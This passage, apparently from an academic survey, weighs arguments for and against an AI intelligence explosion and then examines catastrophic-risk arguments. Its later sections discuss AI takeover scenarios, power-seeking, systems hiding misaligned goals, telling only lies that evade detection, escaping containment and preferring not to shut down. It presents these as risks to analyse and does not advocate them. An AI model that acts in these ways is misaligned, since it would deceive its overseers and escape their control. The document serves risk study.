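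Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, make a more careful argument from information theory. They accept the data-processing inequality, under which processing data cannot increase the information it contains about something outside it, but they explain why this sets a ceiling without showing how close a given method can get. Suppose a coin is in one of 1,024 boxes. The contents of the boxes determine where the coin is, so they contain 10 bits of information about its location. Someone who has opened no boxes has none of those 10 bits. Someone who has opened half of them has 5.5 bits on average, and someone who has opened all but one has all 10. The boxes contain the same 10 bits throughout, but the searcher learns more of them by opening more boxes. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) goes further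 and argues that, for an observer with limited computing power, computation can create information.

Zenil and colleagues direct their main objection at an AI that learns only by imitating its own output. Let *Q* be the distribution of outputs that the current model produces and *R* the distribution its successor produces. If the successor trains only to match samples from *Q*, its average loss is:

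*H*(*Q*) + *D*(*Q*‖*R*)

When an AI with output distribution *Q* generates text and a successor with distribution *R* is trained on it, the expected loss is *H*(*Q*) + *D*(*Q*‖*R*). *H*(*Q*) is fixed, and *D*(*Q*‖*R*) measures how far *R* departs from *Q*, so the loss is smallest when the successor is an exact copy. With a finite number of samples the copy is imperfect, and in a simple model each generation loses a little variety. So there is no reason to expect an AI to improve by generating more text and training on it.

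The conclusion follows from the theorem, but only for systems with no independent check on what they produce. A program that learns Go from its own games can use the rules to determine who won. An AI that writes proofs can use a proof checker, and one that speeds up code can time the result. Zenil and colleagues say none of these is a counterexample, and they describe their thesis as "narrower than a universal impossibility theorem". According to their title, self-improvement is not near without "symbolic model synthesis", by which they mean building and testing explicit models such as programs or equations, including when a neural network does it.

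*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, sensibly concludes that improving recursively and improving without bound are different claims. But it describes the outside information a system needs as an "unvanishing" stream, which is stronger than the mathematics requires. Suppose each generation mixes its own output with correct data from outside. Whether the error disappears depends on the total amount of correction, not on whether each generation receives some minimum share. If the outside share is a half, then a third, then a quarter and so on, it shrinks towards zero, yet only 1 per cent of the original error remains after 99 generations. If the shares are a quarter, a ninth, a sixteenth and so on, at least half of the error always remains.

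A broad explosion still faces a difficulty. The rules of Go never change, but an AI learning to do science or run a research programme has to decide what counts as progress, and its tests may need to improve along with everything else. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study were weakest at this. This is a good reason to expect trouble, but it doesn't prove that a broad explosion is impossible.

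### The introspection threshold

In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann wondered why machines usually make things simpler than themselves, while living things have sometimes had more complex descendants. He thought that machines below a critical size could build only less complex machines, but that above it the process could become "explosive".

In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) propose introspection as a similar threshold for AI. They define it as a system's ability to simulate its own operations and choose what to modify.

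Zhang and colleagues start from Kleene's second recursion theorem. For any computable way of transforming programs, there is a program that behaves exactly like its own transformed version. If the transformation is "simulate this program for a limited time, evaluate the result, and modify the program accordingly", the theorem guarantees that some program does all of this to itself. They prove that a program built this way can reach any other program through a finite series of modifications. They also prove a converse, that any finite, self-contained program with complete control over its own modification must contain a complete description of itself and a way to read and run that description.

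Zhang and colleagues go further with the threshold, conjecturing that a system can sustain recursive self-modification only if it starts with this architecture. They find no evidence that current language models have it. For example, nobody has established that deployed models can inspect and control their own weights, the numbers that training adjusts. They present this as an assessment of how the models work, not as a consequence of Kleene's theorem.

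Even if the conjecture is true, a laboratory can have a feedback loop without any system that meets its condition. The agents' code and weights are files, which other agents can copy, retrain and test. Agents can also build a new model as a successor, which requires knowledge of how to train models but not a complete description of themselves. Human researchers have improved AI for decades without being able to simulate their own brains.

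The conjecture fits better with what happens when a language model works alone. Zhang and colleagues point out that a method in which a model repeatedly criticises and revises its own answers stops helping after a few rounds. But a lack of outside feedback explains this at least as well as a lack of introspection. Zhang and colleagues also suggest ways AI systems might reach the threshold, so they don't regard it as a permanent barrier.

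### Ord's theorem about generation time

Ord's theorem is about the feedback loop itself, so it needs a much shorter step to reach AI. Real improvements arrive in steps, because designing and training a better system takes time. Let *T*ₙ be the generation time of the *n*th turn of the loop, and let Δ*A*ₙ be how much capability rises in that turn. Capability reaches a mathematical singularity if and only if two conditions hold:

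- The Zeno condition: *T*₁ + *T*₂ + *T*₃ + … has a finite sum.
- The boundlessness condition: Δ*A*₁ + Δ*A*₂ + Δ*A*₃ + … grows beyond every finite level.

If the generation times have no finite sum, only finitely many turns finish before any given date. Each turn adds a finite amount, so capability is finite on that date. If the total gain has a finite limit, capability stays bounded even after infinitely many turns. But if the times have a finite sum and the total gain has no finite limit, infinitely many turns finish by a definite date, and capability has passed every finite level by then.

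Easily meeting one condition doesn't make up for failing the other. If the generation times are a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, their sum is infinite, so there is no singularity even if every turn multiplies *A* by 2^*A*. If the times in years shrink very slightly faster, as 1/*n*^1.01, they add up to a little over a hundred years, and a singularity arrives at the end of that period even if the gains are only 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on.

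So there can be no singularity if generation time has a minimum, however short. Ord considers it highly unlikely that anyone could make generation times arbitrarily short, which seems right for anything that involves training a model or making a chip. This argument may be the closest anyone has come to proving that AI research can't lead to a singularity.

But the theorem doesn't rule out an explosion. Suppose every generation takes exactly six months and raises capability from *A* to *A* + *A*². Starting from 1, capability goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 in two and a half years, then passes ten trillion six months later. It is finite at every date, as the theorem requires. If the same rule operated continuously instead of in steps, capability would become infinite after the first six months. Taking generation time into account therefore changes the mathematics a great deal, but it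 would matter less to people living through the growth.

Squaring is an extreme assumption, but much milder ones lead to the same conclusion. Ord considers growth of 10, 20 and then 30 per cent in successive months. If that pattern lasted a year, capability would rise about 310-fold, again with no singularity. He also points out that if AI only made research ten times as fast, without further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress.

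A singularity can also occur without an explosion. Suppose we measure an AI by the average time it works before making a mistake. If it stops making mistakes on some narrow kind of task, this measure becomes infinite. But its reliability on those tasks has only risen to 100 per cent, and it may still be unable to do anything else.

To rule out an explosion, a critic would have to show that there is both a minimum time per generation and a maximum gain per generation. If each generation took at least six months and gained at most 10 per cent, a hundredfold rise would take at least 24.5 years. That is too slow to be the explosion some people expect within a few years, but fast enough to count as one for Chalmers.

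### Proving too much

An argument proves too much if its reasoning would also rule out something we know happened. Yudkowsky's comparison with chimpanzees counts against any argument that implies humans could not have far surpassed them.

The test is fair when an argument is about minds in general. The no-free-lunch theorem and the laws of physics apply to chimpanzees and humans as much as to AI. Chollet also argues that a brain with smarter parts will have more trouble coordinating them. If that were enough to prevent a large rise in intelligence, it should have prevented the one that separates humans from chimpanzees.

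The human case is not a fair counterexample to an argument that depends on how a rise in intelligence comes about. Natural selection produced the difference between chimpanzees and humans over millions of years, with the environment constantly testing the results. Chimpanzees did not design humans. So the human case can't refute an argument that a system can't fully redesign itself, that it can't improve without outside feedback, or that experiments will slow research down. It also can't show that such a rise would be fast, or that a second one would follow.

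Chollet could also reply that culture explains much of the gap, since a person who grew up alone in a forest would not build a rocket either. But chimpanzees raised among people don't build rockets, so brains must account for at least part of the difference.

| Argument | Would it have ruled out humans far surpassing chimpanzees? | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|
| No free lunch | Yes, if it rules out a large rise in general ability | The inference from the theorem is invalid |
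| Physical limits | Yes, if the mere existence of a limit were enough | The critic has to show that the limit is near |
| Löb's theorem | No, because natural selection proves nothing before making a change | Large gains don't require proof, but an AI that insists on proof may still get stuck |
| Training only on one's own output | No, because the environment tested every change | Nothing against the argument, which is about closed systems |
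| The introspection threshold | No, because chimpanzees did not redesign themselves | Self-knowledge isn't necessary for every kind of improvement |
| Too little computing power for experiments | No, because it concerns how fast research can go | Nothing either way |

The history of AI research is a better test for arguments about design. People can't prove that their own reasoning is sound, can't fully describe their own brains and have to wait for experiments, yet they have built a long series of better AI systems. Any argument that implies they couldn't have done this must contain a mistake. An argument that passes this test may still fail for other reasons, and the history doesn't show that AI could do the same work quickly or without people.

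## How much belief is left when the argument fails

Nobody has proved that an intelligence explosion is impossible, so refuting an argument for one lowers its probability without taking it to zero. The remaining probability depends on how likely an explosion is if the argument is unsound, which the refutation doesn't establish.

### The arithmetic of a refutation

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give the relevant formula. Let X be an event, such as an intelligence explosion, and let A be the claim that a particular argument about it is sound. Then:

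P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Here P(X | A) is the probability of X if the argument is sound, and P(X | not A) is the probability of X if it isn't.

They use the formula to check reassuring calculations about disasters. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure is only P(X | A), the probability if the report's argument is sound, because it leaves out the chance of mistakes that its authors haven't noticed. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. One in a thousand is probably too low for the chance of a flaw, since a study of biomedical papers estimated that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred if every paper got the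 scrutiny that papers in top journals get.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) makes the same point about the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some feared would create a dangerous black hole. The physicist Michelangelo Mangano had spoken of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. The chance of a mistake in the reasoning behind that number is far greater than the number itself.

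The formula also applies to anyone who thinks they can prove that an intelligence explosion is impossible. A sound proof would make P(X | A) zero, but P(X) is still above zero if the proof might contain a mistake. Someone who is 95 per cent sure of the proof, and who would give an explosion a 20 per cent chance if the proof were wrong, should still give it a 1 per cent chance overall. When an argument makes an event look almost certain, as Good's did when he wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, doubt about the argument lowers the event's probability.

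Now suppose someone gives an argument for an explosion a 40 per cent chance of being sound, and gives an explosion a 10 per cent chance if the argument is unsound. A sound argument has a true conclusion, so P(X | A) is 1 (ignoring defeaters such as war or a ban). Their belief in an explosion should therefore be:

0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.46

A complete refutation reduces P(A), their confidence in the argument, from 40 per cent to zero, and their belief in the conclusion falls from 46 to 10 per cent. A weaker objection that halves P(A) to 20 per cent leaves their belief at 28 per cent.

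People who disagree about P(X | not A), the probability of an intelligence explosion if the argument fails, may not notice until it does. If two people are both 40 per cent confident in the argument, but one puts P(X | not A) at 1 per cent and the other at 30 per cent, they start out thinking an explosion is about 41 and 58 per cent likely, which seems only a moderate disagreement. After the refutation, their estimates fall to 1 and 30 per cent, a thirtyfold difference.

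How much belief is left also depends on how the argument fails. The 10 per cent is an average over all the ways the argument could be unsound. Suppose there are two, equally likely. If the gains shrink too fast from one generation to the next, an explosion has a 2 per cent chance, because more copies of the same AI would probably face the same problem. If no AI ever becomes a better researcher than its creators, an explosion has an 18 per cent chance, because copies of an AI that only matches them might still start one. A critic who establishes the second failure has refuted the argument completely, but this person should still give an explosion an 18 per cent chance, which is higher than the average.

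### Where the remaining probability comes from

A refutation removes one reason to expect an explosion, but it doesn't justify the 10 per cent in this example. Anyone who keeps the 10 per cent needs another reason for it, which could be a different argument, a trend, expert judgement or a prior.

Another argument for an explosion relies on running many copies of an AI that matches human experts. Chan and colleagues estimate that if such an AI cost about as much to run as today's systems, one leading company would already have enough computing power for the equivalent of millions of top researchers. These companies now employ thousands of researchers. Even if efficiency kept improving only at its current pace, the AI workforce would grow a hundredfold over months or years, while the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

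A second argument helps most when it doesn't share the weakness of the first. Suppose two arguments each have a 40 per cent chance of being sound, and an explosion has a 10 per cent chance if both are unsound. If the arguments are independent, belief starts at about 68 per cent and falls to 46 per cent when a critic refutes one of them. If they depend on the same doubtful premise, so that both are sound or both are unsound, belief starts at 46 per cent and falls to 10 per cent, just as it would with a single argument. Chan and colleagues' argument is partly independent of Chalmers's, because it doesn't need a superior machine, though both need AI research to keep producing large enough gains. The feedback through chips and money in Davidson and colleagues' model is another partly independent reason to expect an explosion, since it could make up for weak returns in software.

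Trends could also support the remaining probability of an intelligence explosion. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reports that the cognitive labour available from AI models is growing more than twentyfold a year, and concludes that a century of technological progress in a decade looks likely even on conservative assumptions. But people can cause such growth without a feedback loop, by buying more chips and hiring more engineers, and a trend can stop. This trend is good evidence that AI will have large effects, but weaker evidence for an intelligence explosion, which has to be self-reinforcing.

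### The dispute over the prior

If the other arguments and trends are weak too, much depends on the prior. Thorstad thinks the prior for an intelligence explosion is low because very fast growth rarely lasts, so its advocates need to give "many excellent reasons" to expect one. He doesn't think it is enough to show that such growth is physically possible, that current evidence doesn't rule it out, or that a few considerations favour it.

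The demand for extraordinary evidence follows from Bayes' rule when the prior is low. Suppose some new evidence is four times as likely to appear if an explosion is coming as it is otherwise. Someone with a prior of 1 per cent should move to about 4 per cent, while someone with a prior of 20 per cent should move to 50 per cent. They can agree about how strong the evidence is and still disagree about how likely an explosion is.

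Thorstad's claim about the burden of proof is a separate matter. People who want others to accept that an explosion is coming should give reasons, and if their reasons are bad, nobody has to agree with them. But this doesn't determine what probability to assign to an explosion. Nobody has proved that a coin hidden under a cup shows heads, yet it would be a mistake to give heads a low probability. Someone who claims that there will be no explosion also has a burden of proof. Low credence in an explosion therefore has to come from a low prior or from evidence against one, not just from an unmet burden of proof.

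Whether the prior should be low depends on what counts as normal growth. Ord summarises a 1993 study of very long-run history by the economist Michael Kremer, which found that the growth rates of both population and the economy have risen substantially over the last million years, roughly in proportion to the number of people alive. Kremer's equations for this produce hyperbolic growth, which would reach infinity at a finite date. On this view, growth has fed on itself and sped up before, and the steady growth of recent generations is a short part of the record.

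World population also shows how such a pattern ends. If the growth rate is exactly proportional to population, and the curve reaches infinity in 2026, as in the 1960 forecast that Thorstad cites, then:

population in billions = *k* ÷ (2026 − year)

The curve matches the 1.6 billion people alive in 1900 if *k* is about 202. With that value, it gives 3.95 billion for 1975, very close to the actual 4 billion. But for 2020, only 45 years later, it gives almost 34 billion, more than four times the real number.

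However, population growth had been speeding up for a very long time before the forecast failed. Ord points out that even if a hyperbolic curve fits only for a short period, the quantity can still rise very far before it levels off.

Still, Kremer's evidence doesn't make a rapid explosion likely. He studied population and economic output, whose growth accelerated over many thousands of years. That gives no direct reason to expect AI to improve a thousandfold in a few years. The historical record does make a prior of one in a million hard to defend, because it shows that self-reinforcing acceleration can happen. But choosing between a prior of 1 per cent and one of 20 per cent requires judgement about which past cases AI most resembles.

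### Absence of evidence

Critics sometimes argue that the long search for a good argument has failed, and that this failure is evidence against an explosion. It can be, if people would probably have found a good argument by now had the claim been true. If the search was less thorough, its failure is weaker evidence, just as you learn little about whether your keys are in a large house by glancing inside.

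For example, suppose the prior probability of an explosion is 20 per cent. Suppose also that researchers would have had a 50 per cent chance of finding a convincing argument if an explosion were coming, and a 10 per cent chance of finding a convincing but mistaken one if it were not. Their failure to find one should then lower the probability to about 12 per cent. If they would have had only a 15 per cent chance of success even when an explosion was coming, it should fall to about 19 per cent.

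The second case is closer to the history of this subject. Chalmers and Bostrom wrote before any AI could do much AI research, and they lacked the crucial facts, such as how quickly the returns to that research diminish. Their failure to establish those facts is weak evidence about what the facts are. If economists with full access to laboratory records kept failing for another decade, that would be much stronger evidence.

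El Louadi (2025) writes in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that the sixty years since Good's paper contain "exactly zero instances" of the intelligence explosion Good described. Defenders often reply that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. El Louadi answers that we must make a Bayesian update towards scepticism about near-term existential catastrophe, given such a long absence and the harms from AI that people can already observe.

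He is right that absence can be evidence, but the absence of an explosion so far is little evidence of what would happen once AI could do AI research. Good predicted an explosion after people had built an ultraintelligent machine. Nobody built one in those sixty years, so people who believed Good and people who didn't would both have expected no explosion. The absence is evidence against the view that the programs of 1985 or 2005 could start one. The harms El Louadi mentions, such as lost jobs, may deserve more attention than an explosion, but they don't make one less likely.

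Even if all sixty years were fair tests, they wouldn't justify much confidence that no explosion is coming. Laplace's rule of succession would give a 1 in 62 chance of an explosion in the next year and about a 14 per cent chance in the next ten. The rule assumes that every year has the same chance, which is clearly wrong here, but it still shows that sixty years without an explosion are compatible with a substantial risk over a decade.

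Some of El Louadi's other evidence is more relevant. He reports that self-improvement experiments produced gains for one or two cycles and then levelled off, and that people conceived every major architectural advance between 2023 and 2025. This is evidence that those systems could not sustain the feedback loop. He also reports that annual spending on research and development rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But scores on the test cannot exceed 100 per cent, so the gains had to shrink as scores approached that limit. Both sides would also predict smooth progress while people did the research. His conclusion that the record refutes the mechanism is therefore too strong. His data also end in 2025, before the rapid rise in the share of research that Claude leads at Anthropic.

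A missing effect is informative when its supposed cause is present. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan writes that in 2025 many people expected software output to explode once AI could write nearly all the code. Many teams have since reached that point, but they ship software only moderately faster, and it remains unclear how much users have benefited. He expects AI research to go the same way, because people will still do the hard-to-specify work between tasks. He calls this precedent the right default expectation, though not a guarantee. It is evidence against the idea that automating most tasks is enough for an intelligence explosion, but it is less informative about what would happen if AI also took over the work between tasks.

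AI research is beginning to provide evidence of this kind. Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates from current data that the feedback loop would have to be roughly five to ten times as strong to sustain itself, but adds that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. Chan and colleagues agree that the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself, but think newer systems are probably approaching that point. If AI did nearly all the research at several companies for a few years and progress didn't speed up, that would be strong evidence against an explosion. The sixty years before 2025 don't provide that evidence, because AI wasn't doing nearly all the research.

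### Expert judgement

If the argument is refuted, expert judgement could replace some of the support it gave. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that there is often no alternative to it. The engineers who warned about the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large statistical trials to rely on, and risk managers routinely have to use imprecise, contested probabilities based on expert opinion.

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Seven participants worked at leading AI companies, four had previously done so, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits. They found seven participants through publications on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, eight through conference workshops, and ten through personal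 contacts and recommendations. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes.

Of the 25 people, 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the premise that AI could achieve recursive self-improvement, but 16 doubted that growth would be explosive because of technical constraints, most often a shortage of computing power. At least 11 people must therefore have ranked the risk among the most severe while doubting explosive growth.

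A researcher can give an event a 5 per cent chance and still consider it one of the worst risks, so "20 of 25" doesn't mean an 80 per cent chance of an explosion. Many participants also worried that automated research would amplify other dangers or outpace regulators, which could happen without an explosion. Field and colleagues didn't publish a probability from each participant, so we can't get a value for P(X | not A) from their results.

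The team acknowledges that the sample isn't representative. Only one in seven of the invited researchers took part, and the search terms favoured people who had already written about the subject, though the team also looked for dissenters. A single author developed the categories for the interviews, and Claude sorted the transcripts for some of the results. The study is more useful for showing why researchers disagree than for estimating how many hold each view.

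The main division was between company researchers, who mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, and academics, who more often saw obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome. Participants gave reasons to discount both views somewhat. Company researchers see new systems early, but their employers need to impress investors. Academics have less reason to exaggerate, but some said that talking about an explosion could damage their reputations. Participants also reported that their colleagues tended to agree with them. Seven researchers from a few companies may therefore have formed their views together, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than seven independent judgements. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that held an expert workshop in July 2025, describes a similar disagreement between observers who see AI's role in research as a sign that full automation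 is coming and those who see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

The most prominent expert statement is a September 2026 working paper by Chan, Clark, the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and others. Diario TI's *Un informe analiza los riesgos de que la IA acelere su propio* notes that the authors give their own views, not necessarily those of their employers. They describe the evidence as preliminary and sometimes mixed.

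Chan and colleagues cite a study in which Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill found central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for the returns to research effort in three areas of AI. Returns above 1 mean that progress would accelerate after full automation. Chan and colleagues calculate that if the returns stayed at those levels and no other bottleneck appeared, progress would be ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half.

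They acknowledge that the evidence on returns comes from limited data and simplified models. The evidence on computing power is mixed, and the evidence that leftover human tasks won't hold research back is indirect. They have no direct evidence on how much slow processes, such as training runs that can last three months or more, would matter. After 2028, the supply of internet data will also grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress, although AI can produce its own training data in fields where a computer can check the answers.

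The paper doesn't turn these judgements into a probability, and small differences in judgement would change the result a lot. Suppose an explosion requires five things: nearly complete automation, high enough returns, enough computing power and data, no serious delay from human tasks, and no serious delay from training. If each has a 60 per cent chance and they are independent, the chance of all five is about 8 per cent. If each has an 80 per cent chance, it is about 33 per cent. The conditions are probably not independent, because an AI good enough to automate all research might also find ways to use less computing power. Multiplying the chances may therefore give too low a figure.

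A paper with 22 authors isn't 22 independent pieces of evidence, because the authors had to agree on the wording. They also include Tom Davidson and Anton Korinek, two of the economists who built the model that the paper cites on hard-to-automate tasks. Someone who has already counted that model shouldn't count it again because they signed the paper.

Double counting is an even greater problem when the experts' confidence comes from the refuted argument. If a researcher gives an explosion a 30 per cent chance because Good's argument seems convincing, refuting Good should lower that estimate too. Before using the estimate to justify keeping the remaining 10 per cent, we would have to know what the researcher would say after accepting the refutation. Surveys could ask how likely an explosion is if no individual AI ever becomes a better AI researcher than the people who built it.

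## What rejecting the explosion changes for catastrophic risk

The best-known argument that AI could destroy humanity, made by Bostrom and Yudkowsky, begins with an intelligence explosion. Thorstad thinks critics have paid too little attention to this premise. Without an explosion, the argument is much weaker. But some of its steps are unaffected, and other writers have argued that AI could cause a catastrophe even if there is no explosion.

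### The Bostrom–Yudkowsky argument

An existential catastrophe, in Bostrom's sense, is the premature extinction of Earth's intelligent life or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential for a good future. As Thorstad reconstructs it, the argument that AI may cause one runs like this:

1. An intelligence explosion produces superintelligence within minutes, hours or days, or at most within months or years.
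2. At that speed, one project probably gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to take control of the world.
3. The superintelligence has "cognitive superpowers", such as vastly superhuman skill at strategy and hacking. It can use them to form a singleton, a world in which a single agent makes the decisions at the highest level.
4. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal (the orthogonality thesis), so a superintelligence need not want what people want.
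5. Some things, such as resources and survival, help with almost any final goal, so agents with very different goals are likely to pursue them (the instrumental convergence thesis).
6. Unless people take significant corrective measures, humanity may therefore soon suffer an existential catastrophe.

The explosion matters most to step 2, because the same lead in time gives a larger lead in capability when capability grows faster. Suppose one laboratory is six months ahead of another. If capability doubles every year, the leader's systems are about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's. If it doubles every month, they are 64 times as capable.

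| Step | What happens to it without an explosion |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence arrives within minutes to years | It loses its main support, though something else could still make progress fast |
| One project gains a decisive advantage | It loses most of its support, because rivals have time to catch up |
| The AI has superpowers and forms a singleton | It is unclear how great the AI's abilities would be, and a singleton is less likely |
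| Orthogonality | Unaffected |
| Instrumental convergence | Unaffected |
| Catastrophe follows | It needs a new argument that AI systems could bring one about |

The orthogonality thesis is about which goals are possible at a given level of intelligence, however long it took to get there. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives the example of an AI that tries to lose at chess. Making it more intelligent won't lead it to discover that it ought to win. Carlsmith also cites Chalmers's point that intelligence and good goals could still tend to go together in practice, even if they don't have to. That would be reassuring, but it doesn't depend on whether there is an explosion.

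How much rejecting an explosion lowers the overall risk of catastrophe depends on how dangerous AI would be without one. Suppose someone gives an explosion a 30 per cent chance, and gives catastrophe a 20 per cent chance with an explosion and a 4 per cent chance without one. The total risk is 8.8 per cent. If a critic persuades them to lower the chance of an explosion to 5 per cent, the total falls only to 4.8 per cent. But if they had put the risk without an explosion at 0.1 per cent, the total would fall from about 6.1 to 1.1 per cent. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Thorstad's paper suggests only that doubts about an explosion should reduce concern about AI insofar as the concern comes from an argument like Bostrom and Yudkowsky's.

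### Arguments that do without an explosion

Carlsmith offers the most detailed of these arguments. He claims that by 2070:

1. It will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or persuasion. These systems will also make plans and understand what they could gain from power over people.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
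3. It will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in ways that together cause over a trillion dollars of damage.
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Each of his probabilities assumes that the earlier claims are true. He gives the first three 65, 80 and 40 per cent, which multiply to about 21 per cent. His overall estimate in 2021 was about 5 per cent, so he must have given the last three a joint probability of roughly 25 per cent. By May 2022 he had raised the total to more than 10 per cent. He calls these figures highly unstable, but they show which claims he doubts, and none of those claims is about an explosion. He thinks that very rapid progress would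 make things worse, but that serious risks can arise without it.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo and the philosopher Adam Bales focus on how a system could acquire bad goals in training. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes their concern that a goal can work well in training and badly elsewhere. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, and it came to value the keys as well. It collected keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. Ngo and Bales add that people may not notice a bad goal, because advanced systems are hard to interpret and a system with such a goal might have a reason to hide it.

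In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) consider a wider range of causes, without assuming that anyone will build AI with general human-level abilities or that future systems will seek power. Catastrophe might start with an AI pursuing the wrong goal, people using AI to do harm, a careless organisation, or competitors rushing to deploy unsafe systems. In one scenario, no disaster occurs, but people hand over more and more important decisions to AI until they can no longer take them back. Sienicki and Sienicki give no probabilities, and they insist that every step towards catastrophe needs its own evidence. Showing that AI could cause a war or a financial collapse doesn't show that nobody would survive or recover.

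### Whether AI would seek that much power

Thorstad challenges the power-seeking arguments directly in a 2026 paper, so a critic can't be accused of refuting the explosion and ignoring the alternatives. He distinguishes three easily confused claims: that power is useful for many goals, that many intelligent agents will pursue some power, and that many of them will pursue so much that success would permanently disempower humanity. Only the third supports a prediction of catastrophe. For example, Thorstad would find more money useful for many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

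An AI's goals might also be wrong in ways that hardly matter. A system that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would have an undesirable goal, and so be misaligned, but it would be very unlikely to take over the world because of it. Defenders of the argument often use more alarming examples. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can test treatments. Thorstad put this plan to the language model GPT-4o, which refused and explained why it would be wrong.

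He is right that modern systems don't take instructions as literally as Russell's imaginary one. But a model's answer in a short conversation is weak evidence of how it would behave over months of work with real resources. On one of Chen and colleagues' tests, even the version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released fell well short of perfect behaviour. A system can apparently know what people want and still not always do it, though this doesn't show that it would ever want to disempower humanity.

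Other defenders have tried to prove that most AI systems would seek power. The best-known theorem, by Alexander Turner and colleagues, compares how many outcomes each choice leaves open. Suppose an AI can shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If we assign its values to the four outcomes in every possible order, shutting down is best in only a quarter of the cases, so in most cases the AI would rather stay on.

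Thorstad replies that training doesn't shuffle values at random. There are many more ways to harm an old woman than to help her across the street, but this doesn't make a well-brought-up person likely to harm her. He adds that if counting outcomes were enough, designers could replace the shutdown state with thousands of harmless states in which the AI counts sheep, and most systems would then choose to count sheep. If a sophisticated AI wouldn't be fooled by this, we can't predict what it will do from the number of outcomes. This seems a good reply to the theorem, though it leaves open whether actual training will produce a dangerous goal.

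### Time to react

In his earlier paper, Thorstad welcomes arguments that don't rely on an explosion, but warns that they face three hurdles that Bostrom and Yudkowsky's argument doesn't. One is that slower progress gives rival projects time to compete for power and everyone else time to learn about AI and respond, which makes it harder to see how a single system could end up in control.

Carlsmith replies that the AI that takes power doesn't have to be a single system. No one person or institution rules the world, yet chimpanzees have no say in how it is run. Similarly, many AI systems could compete with each other and still leave people without power. So rival projects offer protection only if at least some of them have AI that stays on people's side.

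Carlsmith also doubts that people would make good use of the extra time. He expects early failures, such as an AI that lies or breaks out of a contained environment, to serve as warnings. But developers who penalise the lies they catch may end up with a system that tells only lies they can't catch. More capable systems will also be better at recognising when they would get caught, so the warnings could stop before anyone has solved the problem. Some companies or governments may also go ahead despite the warnings. Climate change, for example, was still getting worse when he wrote, although scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus on climate change in the 1980s.

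Still, people have sometimes held back. Carlsmith's examples are human cloning and, after several accidents, nuclear power. He thinks corrections of this kind could well be enough to prevent a catastrophe. The extra time therefore reduces the risk, but how much depends on whether the early failures are visible and whether anyone can make the others stop.

Sienicki and Sienicki describe the problem as a gap between what AI can do and people's ability to control it. Slow progress in AI helps only if control improves at least as quickly. A widening gap doesn't prove there is danger, since the safeguards may have started with a large margin. It's also possible that a constant gap is already unsafe.

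### Enough power to cause a catastrophe

Without an explosion, an AI may also lack anything like Bostrom's superpowers. Carlsmith lists more ordinary means, including hacking, money, social influence and access to weapons. Thorstad objects that Carlsmith hasn't shown how these would add up to an existential catastrophe. He points out that even using every nuclear weapon to kill as many people as possible would probably fall far short of that. An AI that caused financial disasters or misfired some missiles would fall much further short.

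Carlsmith agrees that getting and keeping power is much harder than seeking it. But AI systems that had taken power might actively prevent people from recovering it, which the comparison with nuclear weapons leaves out. Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread, and the survivors of a nuclear war could begin to rebuild. If AI systems took power, humanity could lose control permanently even if most people survived.

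Large numbers of AIs could also make up for a lack of superpowers. A commenter under the Effective Altruism Forum's *Summary* of Thorstad's paper concedes that growth in AI research may not produce machines that are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, but argues that it may matter just as much in practice if AI supplies orders of magnitude more intellectual labour than people do. Someone who rejects every kind of explosion would reject this scenario too, because it is the labour explosion again. But companies could also build a large AI workforce gradually, without an explosion, by buying more chips.

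These replies make a catastrophe easier to imagine but don't show that one is likely. In October 2026, Sienicki and Sienicki still wrote that many proposed scenarios depend on abilities no AI has demonstrated, or on conditions that may never arise. Of Thorstad's three hurdles, this one looks the hardest to clear.

### Acting now or later

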